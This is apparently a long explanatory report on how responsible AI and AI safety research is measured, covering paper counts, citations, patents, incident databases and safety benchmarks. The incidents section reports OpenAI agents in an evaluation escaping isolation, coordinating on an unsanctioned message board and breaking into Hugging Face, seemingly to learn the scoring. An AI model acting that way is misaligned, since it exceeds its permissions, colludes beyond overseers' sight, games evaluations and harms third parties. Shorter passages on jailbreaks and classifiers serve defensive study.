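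ICML's acceptance rate barely changed, from 26.9% to 26.6%, so the number of accepted papers doubled along with submissions. The extra submissions may have been about as good as the earlier ones, or reviewers may have judged papers against each other and accepted roughly the best quarter, regardless of overall quality. NeurIPS reports that its 2025 decisions rested on scientific merit and that space played a negligible role. That rules out a simple limit on places, but the standard for acceptance could still have shifted with the submissions.

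This growth will affect the next edition of the AI Index. Responsible AI made up 7.7% of ICML's accepted papers in 2025, or about 250. If the share stays the same, ICML will contribute about 500 in 2026. That increase alone would raise the Index's total by 17%, even if the subject's share of researchers' attention did not grow.

Reviewers are struggling to keep up. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, also have a heavier load. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026), one area chair reports having to handle 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and finding it hard. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each.

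The NeurIPS chairs say scale makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and reviewers had to judge papers on unfamiliar subjects. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

Some evidence suggests that growth in submissions doesn't ruin peer review. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times, although the conference received more than five times as many submissions in 2021. Their decisions were still noisy. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The second experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show whether reviewing has stayed as consistent since.

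Invented references are one sign that authors are checking their papers less carefully. ICLR's organizers ran software on every submission to find citations of papers that don't exist (ICLR, 2026). The software made many mistakes, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference.

Biomedical research has the same problem. A news item collected with Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, a medical database. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did. The rate rose tenfold, but more than 99% of papers still had no invented references. An invented reference shows carelessness, but it doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong.

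### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI can now produce the research as well as the text. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error broke an argument in one and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation.

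OpenAI's release of AI-generated math papers shows how much a count can depend on the unit. OpenAI published 722 papers but had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
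| Manuscripts left a day later | 719 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Papers at the AI Index's six conferences | 0 |

Counting manuscripts gives a total nearly twice the number of problems. The Index's method would count none of the results, however important, because OpenAI posted them in an online code repository.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, a low rate that covers only the errors found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more would probably turn up. The way the error spread also matters for counting, because one mistake can invalidate several papers that build on each other. A large group of related papers is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

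The 722 manuscripts equal almost half the number of responsible AI papers that the AI Index counted for all of 2025. A company could produce safety papers on the same scale, but they would be harder for readers to check. A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is valid, whereas a claim that an explanation helps loan officers catch mistakes has to be tested with loan officers.

Interpretability lies between the two, since researchers can test many of its claims by changing a model and observing the effect. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls it a "dream problem for research agents" for this reason. AI models already carry out interpretability research when told to, and Tan argues that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an AI agent followed its plan, whether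 its results can be reproduced, and whether its findings extend to new cases. If checking is the bottleneck, the number of papers checked would be a better indicator of progress than the number written.

### Work outside the conferences

A count of conference papers also misses research that people publish elsewhere or not at all. Much of the recent dispute over how to interpret neural networks took place in essays and company posts, including Cammarata's essay and Anthropic's two reports on neurons. System cards, the documents that developers release with new models, describe safety tests that may never appear in papers. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run internal evaluations that they rarely disclose in a comparable form.

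Nobody knows how much safety work stays inside companies, but staffing figures suggest what the conferences miss. According to a September 2025 estimate, technical AI safety organizations had about 620 full-time staff. Around 100 of them, or 16%, worked at three organizations that mainly test models: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Yet only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, or 2.4%, were tests of dangerous capabilities. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the papers span eight years and the testers also study subjects such as deception, but a gap this large suggests that the people who test models publish most of their findings in reports rather than conference papers.

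The share of work that the count misses can also change. The count will understate growth if companies become more secretive, and it overstates growth when researchers start submitting to conferences the kind of work they used to post online.

Failed experiments are the other large gap. Suppose 20 teams independently try a fairness method that doesn't work, each using a statistical test with the usual 5% rate of false successes. On average, one team will wrongly find that the method works. If only that team publishes, the lender will find one paper in favor of the method and none against it, and the count will rise by one. Publishing the 19 failures would keep the lender from relying on a method that doesn't work.

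Anne Scheel and colleagues estimated the strength of this selection in psychology by comparing ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, so selective publication may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it.

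There are no comparable figures for AI safety. Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a blog post, and they influenced what other researchers did next. The AI Index would have missed these results, which were among the more useful interpretability findings of 2025, while counting papers on the method they called into question.

### Slower turnover in large fields

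Even if every paper is sound, a field can produce more papers than its researchers can absorb. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that this makes it harder for new ideas to catch on. They analyzed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across 241 subjects, with artificial intelligence among the ten largest.

Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers and judge new work by its relation to them, so researchers have an incentive to stay close to well-known work. New ideas also compete with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none gets far.

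Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern as one field grew:

| Papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each subject's 50 most cited papers in consecutive years, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. Their model predicts a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers keep their yearly citation counts on average, while the counts for papers just outside the top 1% fall by about 17% a year.

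Most papers in crowded fields never attract attention, and those that do usually attract it almost at once. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1%, the predicted median time to reach it was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000.

These are correlations, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they age, so age may be responsible instead of size. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* describes how a young field might explore many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. The correlation with size remained significant after they accounted for the passage of time, but this doesn't establish causation.

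Stable citations don't necessarily mean a stagnant field, either. The most cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place every year since 1982, and Chu and Evans readily admit that molecular biology hasn't stood still. (The paper describes a way to measure protein, which biologists cite because they use it.)

It isn't clear how far the findings apply to responsible AI. The conferences that the Index covers publish about 1,500 responsible AI papers a year, so the field looks small enough for new ideas to still spread gradually. But its researchers also have to follow the rest of AI, which is enormous. Chu and Evans didn't test subfields, and their data end in 2014. Their study gives good reason to doubt that ten times as many papers will bring ten times as much progress, but it doesn't show how much progress to expect from a given number of papers.

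### The dispute over disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which tries to separate papers that replace earlier work from those that build on it. For a given paper, let

- a = later papers that cite it but none of its references
- b = later papers that cite both it and at least one of its references
- c = later papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

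Then

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

If a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, then D = 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers cite the paper without citing its sources, and a score near −1 means they cite both.

The first two columns of results in the table are from Chu and Evans. The last column is the number of papers multiplied by the share that are highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5% of all papers on the disruption measure.

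| Papers in a field per year | D above zero | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields have more highly disruptive papers, but these make up a much smaller share of the total. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so greater volume has some value, with diminishing returns.

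In a better-known 2023 study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied a version of this measure to 45 million papers and a large set of patents to track change over time. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew.

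Critics think much of the decline in disruption comes from the data. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to those references, so b and c are both zero and D is automatically 1. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues found many such papers in Park's data, especially among the older ones, and attributed the reported decline to them. When they looked up the original documents, most did contain references. Park's team replied that disruption still declines after they exclude or adjust for these papers.

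Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised the separate problem that reference lists have grown longer. Suppose the paper in the example keeps a = 60 and b = 20, but other researchers cite its sources more often and c rises from 20 to 320. Its score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even though citations to the paper itself have not changed.

The missing references are a serious flaw in the original result, and the size of any real decline remains uncertain. The same problems could affect the disruption figures from Chu and Evans, since small fields in their data are often from earlier years. Their findings on citation concentration don't use the disruption measure, so they are more reliable.

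### A problem that grows

Sound and original research can also fall behind if the problem grows. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the largest model has about twenty times as many neurons to examine per token as the smallest. Interpretability methods would have to improve considerably just to explain the newest models as well as they explained the older ones.

New uses of AI create new problems. A method that makes a credit-scoring model fairer may not help once the lender replaces its application form with a chatbot, because the chatbot can treat people differently in its tone, its questions or the products it recommends. The paper describing the method is still sound, but it covers less of what the lender does.

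One crude way to allow for this is to compare safety research with the rest of the field. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, there were about 300 other papers for every narrowly defined safety paper in 2019, and about 15 in 2025. By that standard safety research has been catching up fast, though the AI Index's broader category hasn't gained on the rest of the field, if its figures are right. But the number of other papers is also a poor measure of the problem, since a single new model can create more work for safety researchers than a thousand minor papers.

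### Goodhart's law and the reform of research assessment

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them to control something. The usual wording of this idea comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

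Before anyone rewards paper counts, a productive researcher has more papers because she has done more work. When a university promotes people for publishing more, others can raise their count without doing more work, for instance by splitting one project into three papers. Paper counts then become a weaker measure of work done.

The classic case is Australia, where the government began in the 1990s to distribute some university funding according to publication counts. Linda Butler found that the number of papers rose sharply, with the largest increase in lower-impact journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalyzed the case in 2017 and concluded that the impact of Australian research had improved. Both sides agree that output rose, so the case is stronger evidence that researchers respond to counts than that quality must suffer.

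Chu and Evans write that publishing many articles quickly is the surest route to tenure. Researchers who split their work into more papers to win promotion also inflate the AI Index's count, though hardly anyone writes a paper for that purpose. A government that set a target for its score on the Vibrancy Tool would add a more direct incentive to raise the count.

Reformers have mostly asked universities and funders to read research instead of counting it. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013) tells them not to judge a paper by the journal it appeared in. The Leiden Manifesto (2015) says that numbers should support expert judgment, not replace it, and recommends using several indicators because a single one invites gaming. The UK's 2021 assessment of its universities applied a similar idea by asking for an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher, however many each had written,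 so a department gained nothing by submitting more.

Chu and Evans reject limits on the number of papers as impractical and warn that limits alone could push researchers toward safe topics. They suggest that prestigious institutions should reward fewer, deeper and more novel contributions, and that leading journals should give space to work that departs from famous papers.

People compiling an index of countries can't read every paper, but they could borrow the British approach by, for example, asking experts to assess each country's ten best responsible AI papers of the year. This would cost more than a keyword search, and the results would depend on who the experts were. But it would remove the advantage of publishing three thin papers instead of one good one.

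### Counting researchers

Counting researchers avoids some of these problems, since splitting a project into three papers doesn't change the number of people working on it. But headcounts only show how much effort goes into a subject, not what results it produces.

One estimate put the number of people working full-time on AI safety in 2022 at about 400, with 300 on technical research and 100 on areas such as policy. In its September 2025 update, the technical group had doubled to about 600 and the other group had grown to about 500. Over the same period, the number of narrowly defined safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose 15-fold, from 48 to 744.

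Much of the difference must come from people whom the headcount leaves out, since individual researchers surely didn't become eight times as productive. The headcount covers organizations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, and most of the new papers have no link to such groups. It may miss a professor who spends half her time on alignment. Some researchers may also have changed their vocabulary more than the content of their papers.

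The headcount also has errors. The list behind the 2025 figure includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, though a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the center's work was relevant. Correcting errors like these would change the total by a few percent, while including academics could change it much more.

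Having more researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Someone who tracked only the number of chip researchers would have expected much faster progress.

AI agents will make headcounts harder to interpret. If a safety team of ten people starts using agents to run its experiments, it may do several times as much research, but its headcount will still be ten.

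## Whether the research is used in citations, patents and products

More papers and more researchers can improve AI systems only if somebody uses the research. There is no register of the methods AI systems use, so researchers look for indirect evidence, such as citations and patents. But a method for fairer credit scoring could leave all four types of evidence described below without changing any loan decisions.

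| Trace | What it records | Why the lender's system may not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A later paper lists the paper as a reference | The later paper may mention the method only in passing or to criticize it |
| Patent citation | A patent lists the paper as a reference | A company can patent an invention and never build it |
| Code repository | Somebody put code for the paper online | The authors may have posted it themselves, and nobody else has to run it |
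| Company author | At least one author works for a company | Researchers at a company may have no say over its products |

When Adebayo and colleagues showed that Guided Backpropagation failed their checks, for example, their paper gave the method another citation.

The number of papers credited to a company also depends on the counting rule. Suppose one of a paper's four authors works at Google DeepMind and the other three, who led the work, are at a university. Google DeepMind gets credit for a whole paper if any author is enough, a quarter of a paper if the authors share credit equally, and nothing if only the leading organization counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS if any author is enough, and 42 if only the leading organization counts.

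### Why safety papers get more citations

The average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, according to ETO, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This 75% gap could mean safety research is unusually influential, but several other factors affect its size.

Growth in a field can raise the average number of citations per paper even if the papers are no better. Suppose every new paper cites ten papers from the previous year in its own field. If the field publishes 100 papers every year, each gets ten citations on average. If it grows from 100 papers one year to 200 the next, the first year's papers get an average of 20 each. ETO's count of safety articles roughly quadrupled over the period.

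Age probably works in the opposite direction. A fast-growing field has many young papers, which have had little time to collect citations. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, adjust for this by dividing a paper's citations by its age:

w = citations ÷ (current year − publication year + 1)

In 2023, a 2018 paper with 60 citations would score 60 ÷ 6 = 10, and a 2022 paper with 24 would score 24 ÷ 2 = 12. The adjustment is rough because citations don't arrive at a steady rate.

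Topic and authorship matter too. "All AI" includes applied work in subjects where people may cite less, and safety articles more often have American authors, whose papers get more citations on any AI topic. The newer figures in ETO's *AI safety*, for 2019 to 2024, allow a comparison within countries and companies:

| | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
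| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 |

The citation lead of safety articles is 42% in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. At five of the nine companies that appear in both of ETO's lists, safety articles get fewer citations than the company's other AI articles. A fair test would match each safety article with others from the same year, subfield and type of institution. Even then, it would measure only attention from other researchers.

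### Following 1,747 papers into patents and code

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, looked for uses outside academic papers. They started with about 200,000 papers and proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered papers from leading computer science venues and from FAccT and AIES, and added 57,754 papers with public code. Limiting the collection to 2015–2022 and removing surveys, tutorials and benchmarks left 174,705.
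2. They chose 25 terms, mostly from NIST's AI risk framework, and used a language model to score how close each abstract was in meaning to each term. They kept papers above the 99th percentile and excluded those with fewer citations than years since publication.
3. They searched for the remaining papers in the references of US patents and for linked repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

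The researchers ended up with 1,747 responsible AI papers, which is 1% of 174,705. The cutoff determined that total, so the total doesn't measure how much responsible AI research exists. The researchers also dropped "safety", "security" and "robustness" as too general, so the study provides little information about AI safety.

| Topic | Papers | In patents | In repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
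| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

The repository figures are too high for a general rate, because the first step in building the collection deliberately added papers that already had code. Those papers could make up as much as a third of the collection. Most papers with a repository had only one, probably the authors' own.

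Septiandri and colleagues report that 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language-technology papers went into patents or repositories. They describe the rates for responsible AI as lower, but their table doesn't support this. Of the 1,747 responsible AI papers, 894, or 51%, went into at least one of the two, including 63 that went into both.

*Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025), a later study by an overlapping team, reports that 4% of AI papers from 1980 to 2022 went into patents and 18% into repositories. The 5.6% patent rate for responsible AI is slightly higher, but the two groups of papers differ. The responsible AI group excludes rarely cited papers, which raises its rate, and has no papers from before 2015, which lowers it because patents take years to appear.

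To allow for that delay, both studies used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a paper still has no patent citation after a given time:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of papers still under observation without a patent citation, and d is the number that get their first one in that year. Suppose 2 of 100 papers get a patent citation in the first year. Another 48 are too new to follow further, and 1 of the remaining 50 gets one in the second year. Then S = 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, so about 4% of papers get a patent citation within two years. Dividing 3 by 100 would give 3%.

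Septiandri and colleagues found that responsible AI papers took more than eight years on average to reach a patent and one year to reach a repository. Fairness and accountability papers, however, could take more than five years to reach a repository. Their papers cover only eight years, so the patent figure is best treated as a minimum. In the 2025 study, which covers a much longer period, the delay before a patent was 10 to 15 years. Patents are therefore nearly useless for judging whether companies use the responsible AI research of the past few years.

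Patents also tend to cite papers that are already well known. The 97 papers cited in patents had 37% of the academic citations to the whole group. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a prominent example in the sustainability category, is about the cost of maintaining software rather than its effect on the environment. Only nine sustainability papers were cited in patents, so one doubtful classification can noticeably change the category's rate.

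### Companies' research and their patents

Ahmed and colleagues studied companies more directly, collecting about 680,000 papers from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 firms with at least one US patent in AI, and 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities. They used a classifier, trained partly on papers from three responsible AI conferences, to sort the papers into responsible AI, conventional AI and everything else.

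Of the 519 firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published on responsible AI. Responsible AI made up a smaller share of AI research at leading firms than at leading universities, although IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities. Companies' papers were more often about explainability and algorithmic fairness, and less often about human rights or the environment. Keyword searches and a language model produced similar patterns, so the results are less likely to be due to a faulty classifier.

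The research that companies do publish is often cited. Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences had an author from industry.

The researchers then searched a database of more than 32 million citations from US patents to scientific papers. These are the numbers of different papers that appeared in patents:

| | Responsible AI | Conventional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers, all patents | 88 | 7,532 |
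| University papers, all patents | 396 | 15,236 |
| Company papers, AI patents only | 3 | 1,438 |
| University papers, AI patents only | 17 | 1,949 |

The gaps are large, but there were also far fewer responsible AI papers to cite, so a rough rate is more informative. The university data include 30,326 papers that matched responsible AI keywords. If all of them count as responsible AI, patents cited at most 1.3% of them, compared with 2.9% of all the university papers. For companies, the figures are at most 2.7% and 5.1%. Responsible AI papers therefore seem about half as likely as the average paper to be cited in a patent, and some of that difference must be because the field is young.

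The figures for AI patents are even weaker. That dataset ends in 2018, the year of the first FAccT conference, so most of the responsible AI research in the study was published too late to appear in it.

IBM, Microsoft and Google cited responsible AI papers in their patents most often, and they also published the most. One IBM patent describes a way to detect unintended bias in chatbots and cites a paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. The citation is good evidence that IBM's inventors knew of the paper, but someone would have to examine IBM's chatbots to learn whether any of them use the method.

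### The 4% of papers on high-stakes uses

Company research can also miss the places where people use AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers divided credit for joint papers among the institutions that wrote them.

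Only 4% of corporate papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with a group of high-stakes uses and risks that includes medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false statements by models. Among university papers, the share was 6% (217 of 3,578). Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers from the companies, including those on making models more capable, not just their safety research. It also depends on keywords in titles and abstracts. The only published terms for finance are "finance" and "financial", so a paper on loan approvals could easily go uncounted. Some matches aren't about risk, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were also classed as safety and reliability research. The small gap between companies and universities is therefore less important than the low figure for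 both.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish research on harms from their own products, and that outsiders lack the usage data to study those harms themselves. That seems plausible, but a paper count can't rule out that companies study these harms and keep the results private.

The study also shows how much one paper can change a citation average. Corporate papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The data omit the final version of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including that paper would raise the corporate average from 78 to 87.

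### Use without a citation or a patent

Defenders of responsible AI research can fairly say that these measures miss much of its use. A lender doesn't write papers, so it wouldn't cite one. But it could use AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit with more than 70 fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias, to correct its scoring model without leaving any public record. Ahmed and colleagues list this toolkit, ethics offices and certification as examples of what patent data miss. They add that some responsible AI research can't be patented.

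Research can also reach companies through the law. Septiandri and colleagues note that a draft of the EU AI Act referred to datasheets and model cards, two standard ways of documenting data and models that began as research proposals. A compliance officer may fill one in without having heard of the original paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites several studies in which employees used current or expected regulation to get funding for responsible AI work. Such a company might record the spending as compliance even if the method came from a conference paper.

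The best evidence of adoption is a developer's documentation of a released system. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers published a paper on constitutional classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's answers. The researchers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate examples from those rules, and train the classifiers on the examples. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed constitutional classifiers in its safeguards report as part of the protection against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

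The method took about four months to go from paper to product, far less than the decade or more that a patent citation typically takes. But Anthropic developed both the method and the model, so its researchers didn't have to persuade another company to adopt their work. A university team with a fairer way to score loans would have to find a lender willing to use it.

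## Incidents, safety tests and transparency scores compared with paper counts

A company can adopt a method from the research without its systems doing any less harm. AI incident databases, safety tests, and scores for how much developers disclose come closer to measuring results. They have counting problems too, and some of their headline changes come largely from how people collect the data.

### How incidents reach a database

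Stanford HAI takes its incident figures mainly from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review submissions, including some from investigative journalists, and accept a case if AI played a large enough part in it. The database has fewer than 100 incidents for each year before 2022, but 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable, but the editors work slowly, and the collection overrepresents prominent cases and English-language media.

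The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to find incidents in news reports in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than AIID has for all of 2025. January was a peak, but the six-month average of 326 a month is still about eleven times AIID's monthly rate.

Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend heavily on journalism. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both counts will rise even if the number of incidents stays the same.

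Comparing the two lists case by case could show how many incidents they miss. Suppose AIID has 360 incidents for a year, the OECD has 3,600, and 240 appear in both. The OECD has found two-thirds of AIID's incidents. If it finds the same share of all incidents, the true total is 3,600 ÷ ⅔ = 5,400. This estimate would probably still be too low, because well-known incidents tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

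### What a 55% rise means for risk

The AIID count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Three things determine the count:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × chance of being recorded

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the chance of being recorded stayed the same, incidents per use changed by a factor of 1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78. Each use therefore became about 22% less likely to lead to an incident, even though the count rose. Other assumptions give very different answers:

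| Growth in use | Change in the chance of being recorded | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Up 20% |
| 55% | None | None |
| 100% | None | Down 22% |
| 100% | Up 25% | Down 38% |
| 100% | Down 25% | Up 4% |

Choosing between these rows requires usage data, which developers mostly do not publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that none publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

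Even with good data, the rate of incidents per use could mislead. If most of the new use is people asking chatbots for recipes, the rate will fall even if riskier uses, such as screening loan applicants, are as dangerous as before. Total incidents can also rise while the rate falls. If use doubles and the rate falls by 22%, the average use is safer, but there are still 55% more incidents.

### Why the company survey stayed at 8%

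In the AI Index and McKinsey survey of business leaders, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8% in 2024 and 2025. The share that reported none fell from 89% to 87%, and the share that didn't know rose from 3% to 5%.

Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that incidents increased, because the organizations that had any reported more of them:

| Incidents reported | 2024 | 2025 |
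|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The middle of the table supports this reading, but the share of affected organizations with ten or more incidents fell. The average affected organization had 4.1 incidents in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025 if each range is counted at its midpoint and the top range at exactly 10. If organizations in the top range averaged 15 incidents, the overall average was 4.6 in both years. These percentages also cover only the 8% of respondents who had an incident, so the survey is weak evidence of an increase.

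The survey and the databases could still both be right. The survey reports a share, so if more organizations use AI, the same 8% represents more incidents. It also covers only organizations that responded, which presumably excludes the criminals whose frauds appear in the databases. Executives may be unaware of incidents or reluctant to admit them.

In 2025, 25% of organizations said that their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before. This answer deserves some suspicion because only about a third as many reported having any incident that year. Some may have been comparing that year with a worse one, but many were probably guessing that their policies had prevented incidents.

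### A fake shop and a break-in

The databases' totals and the survey's 8% don't reflect how serious each incident was. When the American fabric retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers put up many fake websites with its branding and deep discounts. Customers paid and received nothing, and many later found that their credit cards had been compromised. Stanford HAI uses the case to show how AI tools now help criminals copy a real shop's site in minutes.

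In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Each of these incidents would add one to the count, but the second is much stronger evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. It involved hundreds of AI agents working together against a real company without any person asking them to.

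Weighting incidents by severity would help, but people would disagree about the weights. More members of the public may well have lost money to the fake shops, so a scale based on financial losses could rank them above the break-in. People could also disagree about what counts as one incident. An editor could enter the Joann scam once or enter each fake website separately.

### Which safety results developers publish

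In safety tests, researchers create the situations themselves, so the tests don't depend on journalists noticing a problem. But outsiders can compare models only if someone publishes the results.

The AI Index has a table of seven prominent models' results on nine responsible AI benchmarks, but most of the entries are blank. For example, only GPT-5.2 has a result for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests.

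A blank entry could mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran a private one instead, or disliked the result. If developers are more likely to publish good scores, the average published score will be too high. Developers could also raise the average without improving any model by withholding more bad results.

Independent testing avoids this problem. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Under normal use, most systems rated "good" or "very good". When testers tried to get around the safeguards, nearly every system's score fell, some by a full grade or more. (In its highlights, Stanford HAI writes that scores fell for all of the models.)

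The jailbreak version is still a trial release that identifies systems by number, so it can't show whether a particular developer is improving. The drop also shows how much a safety score depends on the test conditions. A lender's chatbot may protect applicants' data in ordinary conversations and still reveal it to someone who tries fifty different tricks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends drawing on established risk management and developing probabilistic metrics, which could describe how often safeguards fail and not just whether they held in one test.

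### The safetywashing study

Even a real improvement in a safety score may have little to do with safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models get better safety scores simply by becoming more capable. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
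2. They combined these into one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that best separates the models. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The measure in the third step is Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

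ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

Ren and colleagues arranged all the scores so that higher meant safer. A positive correlation in the table therefore means that more capable models tended to have better safety scores.

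| What the test covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
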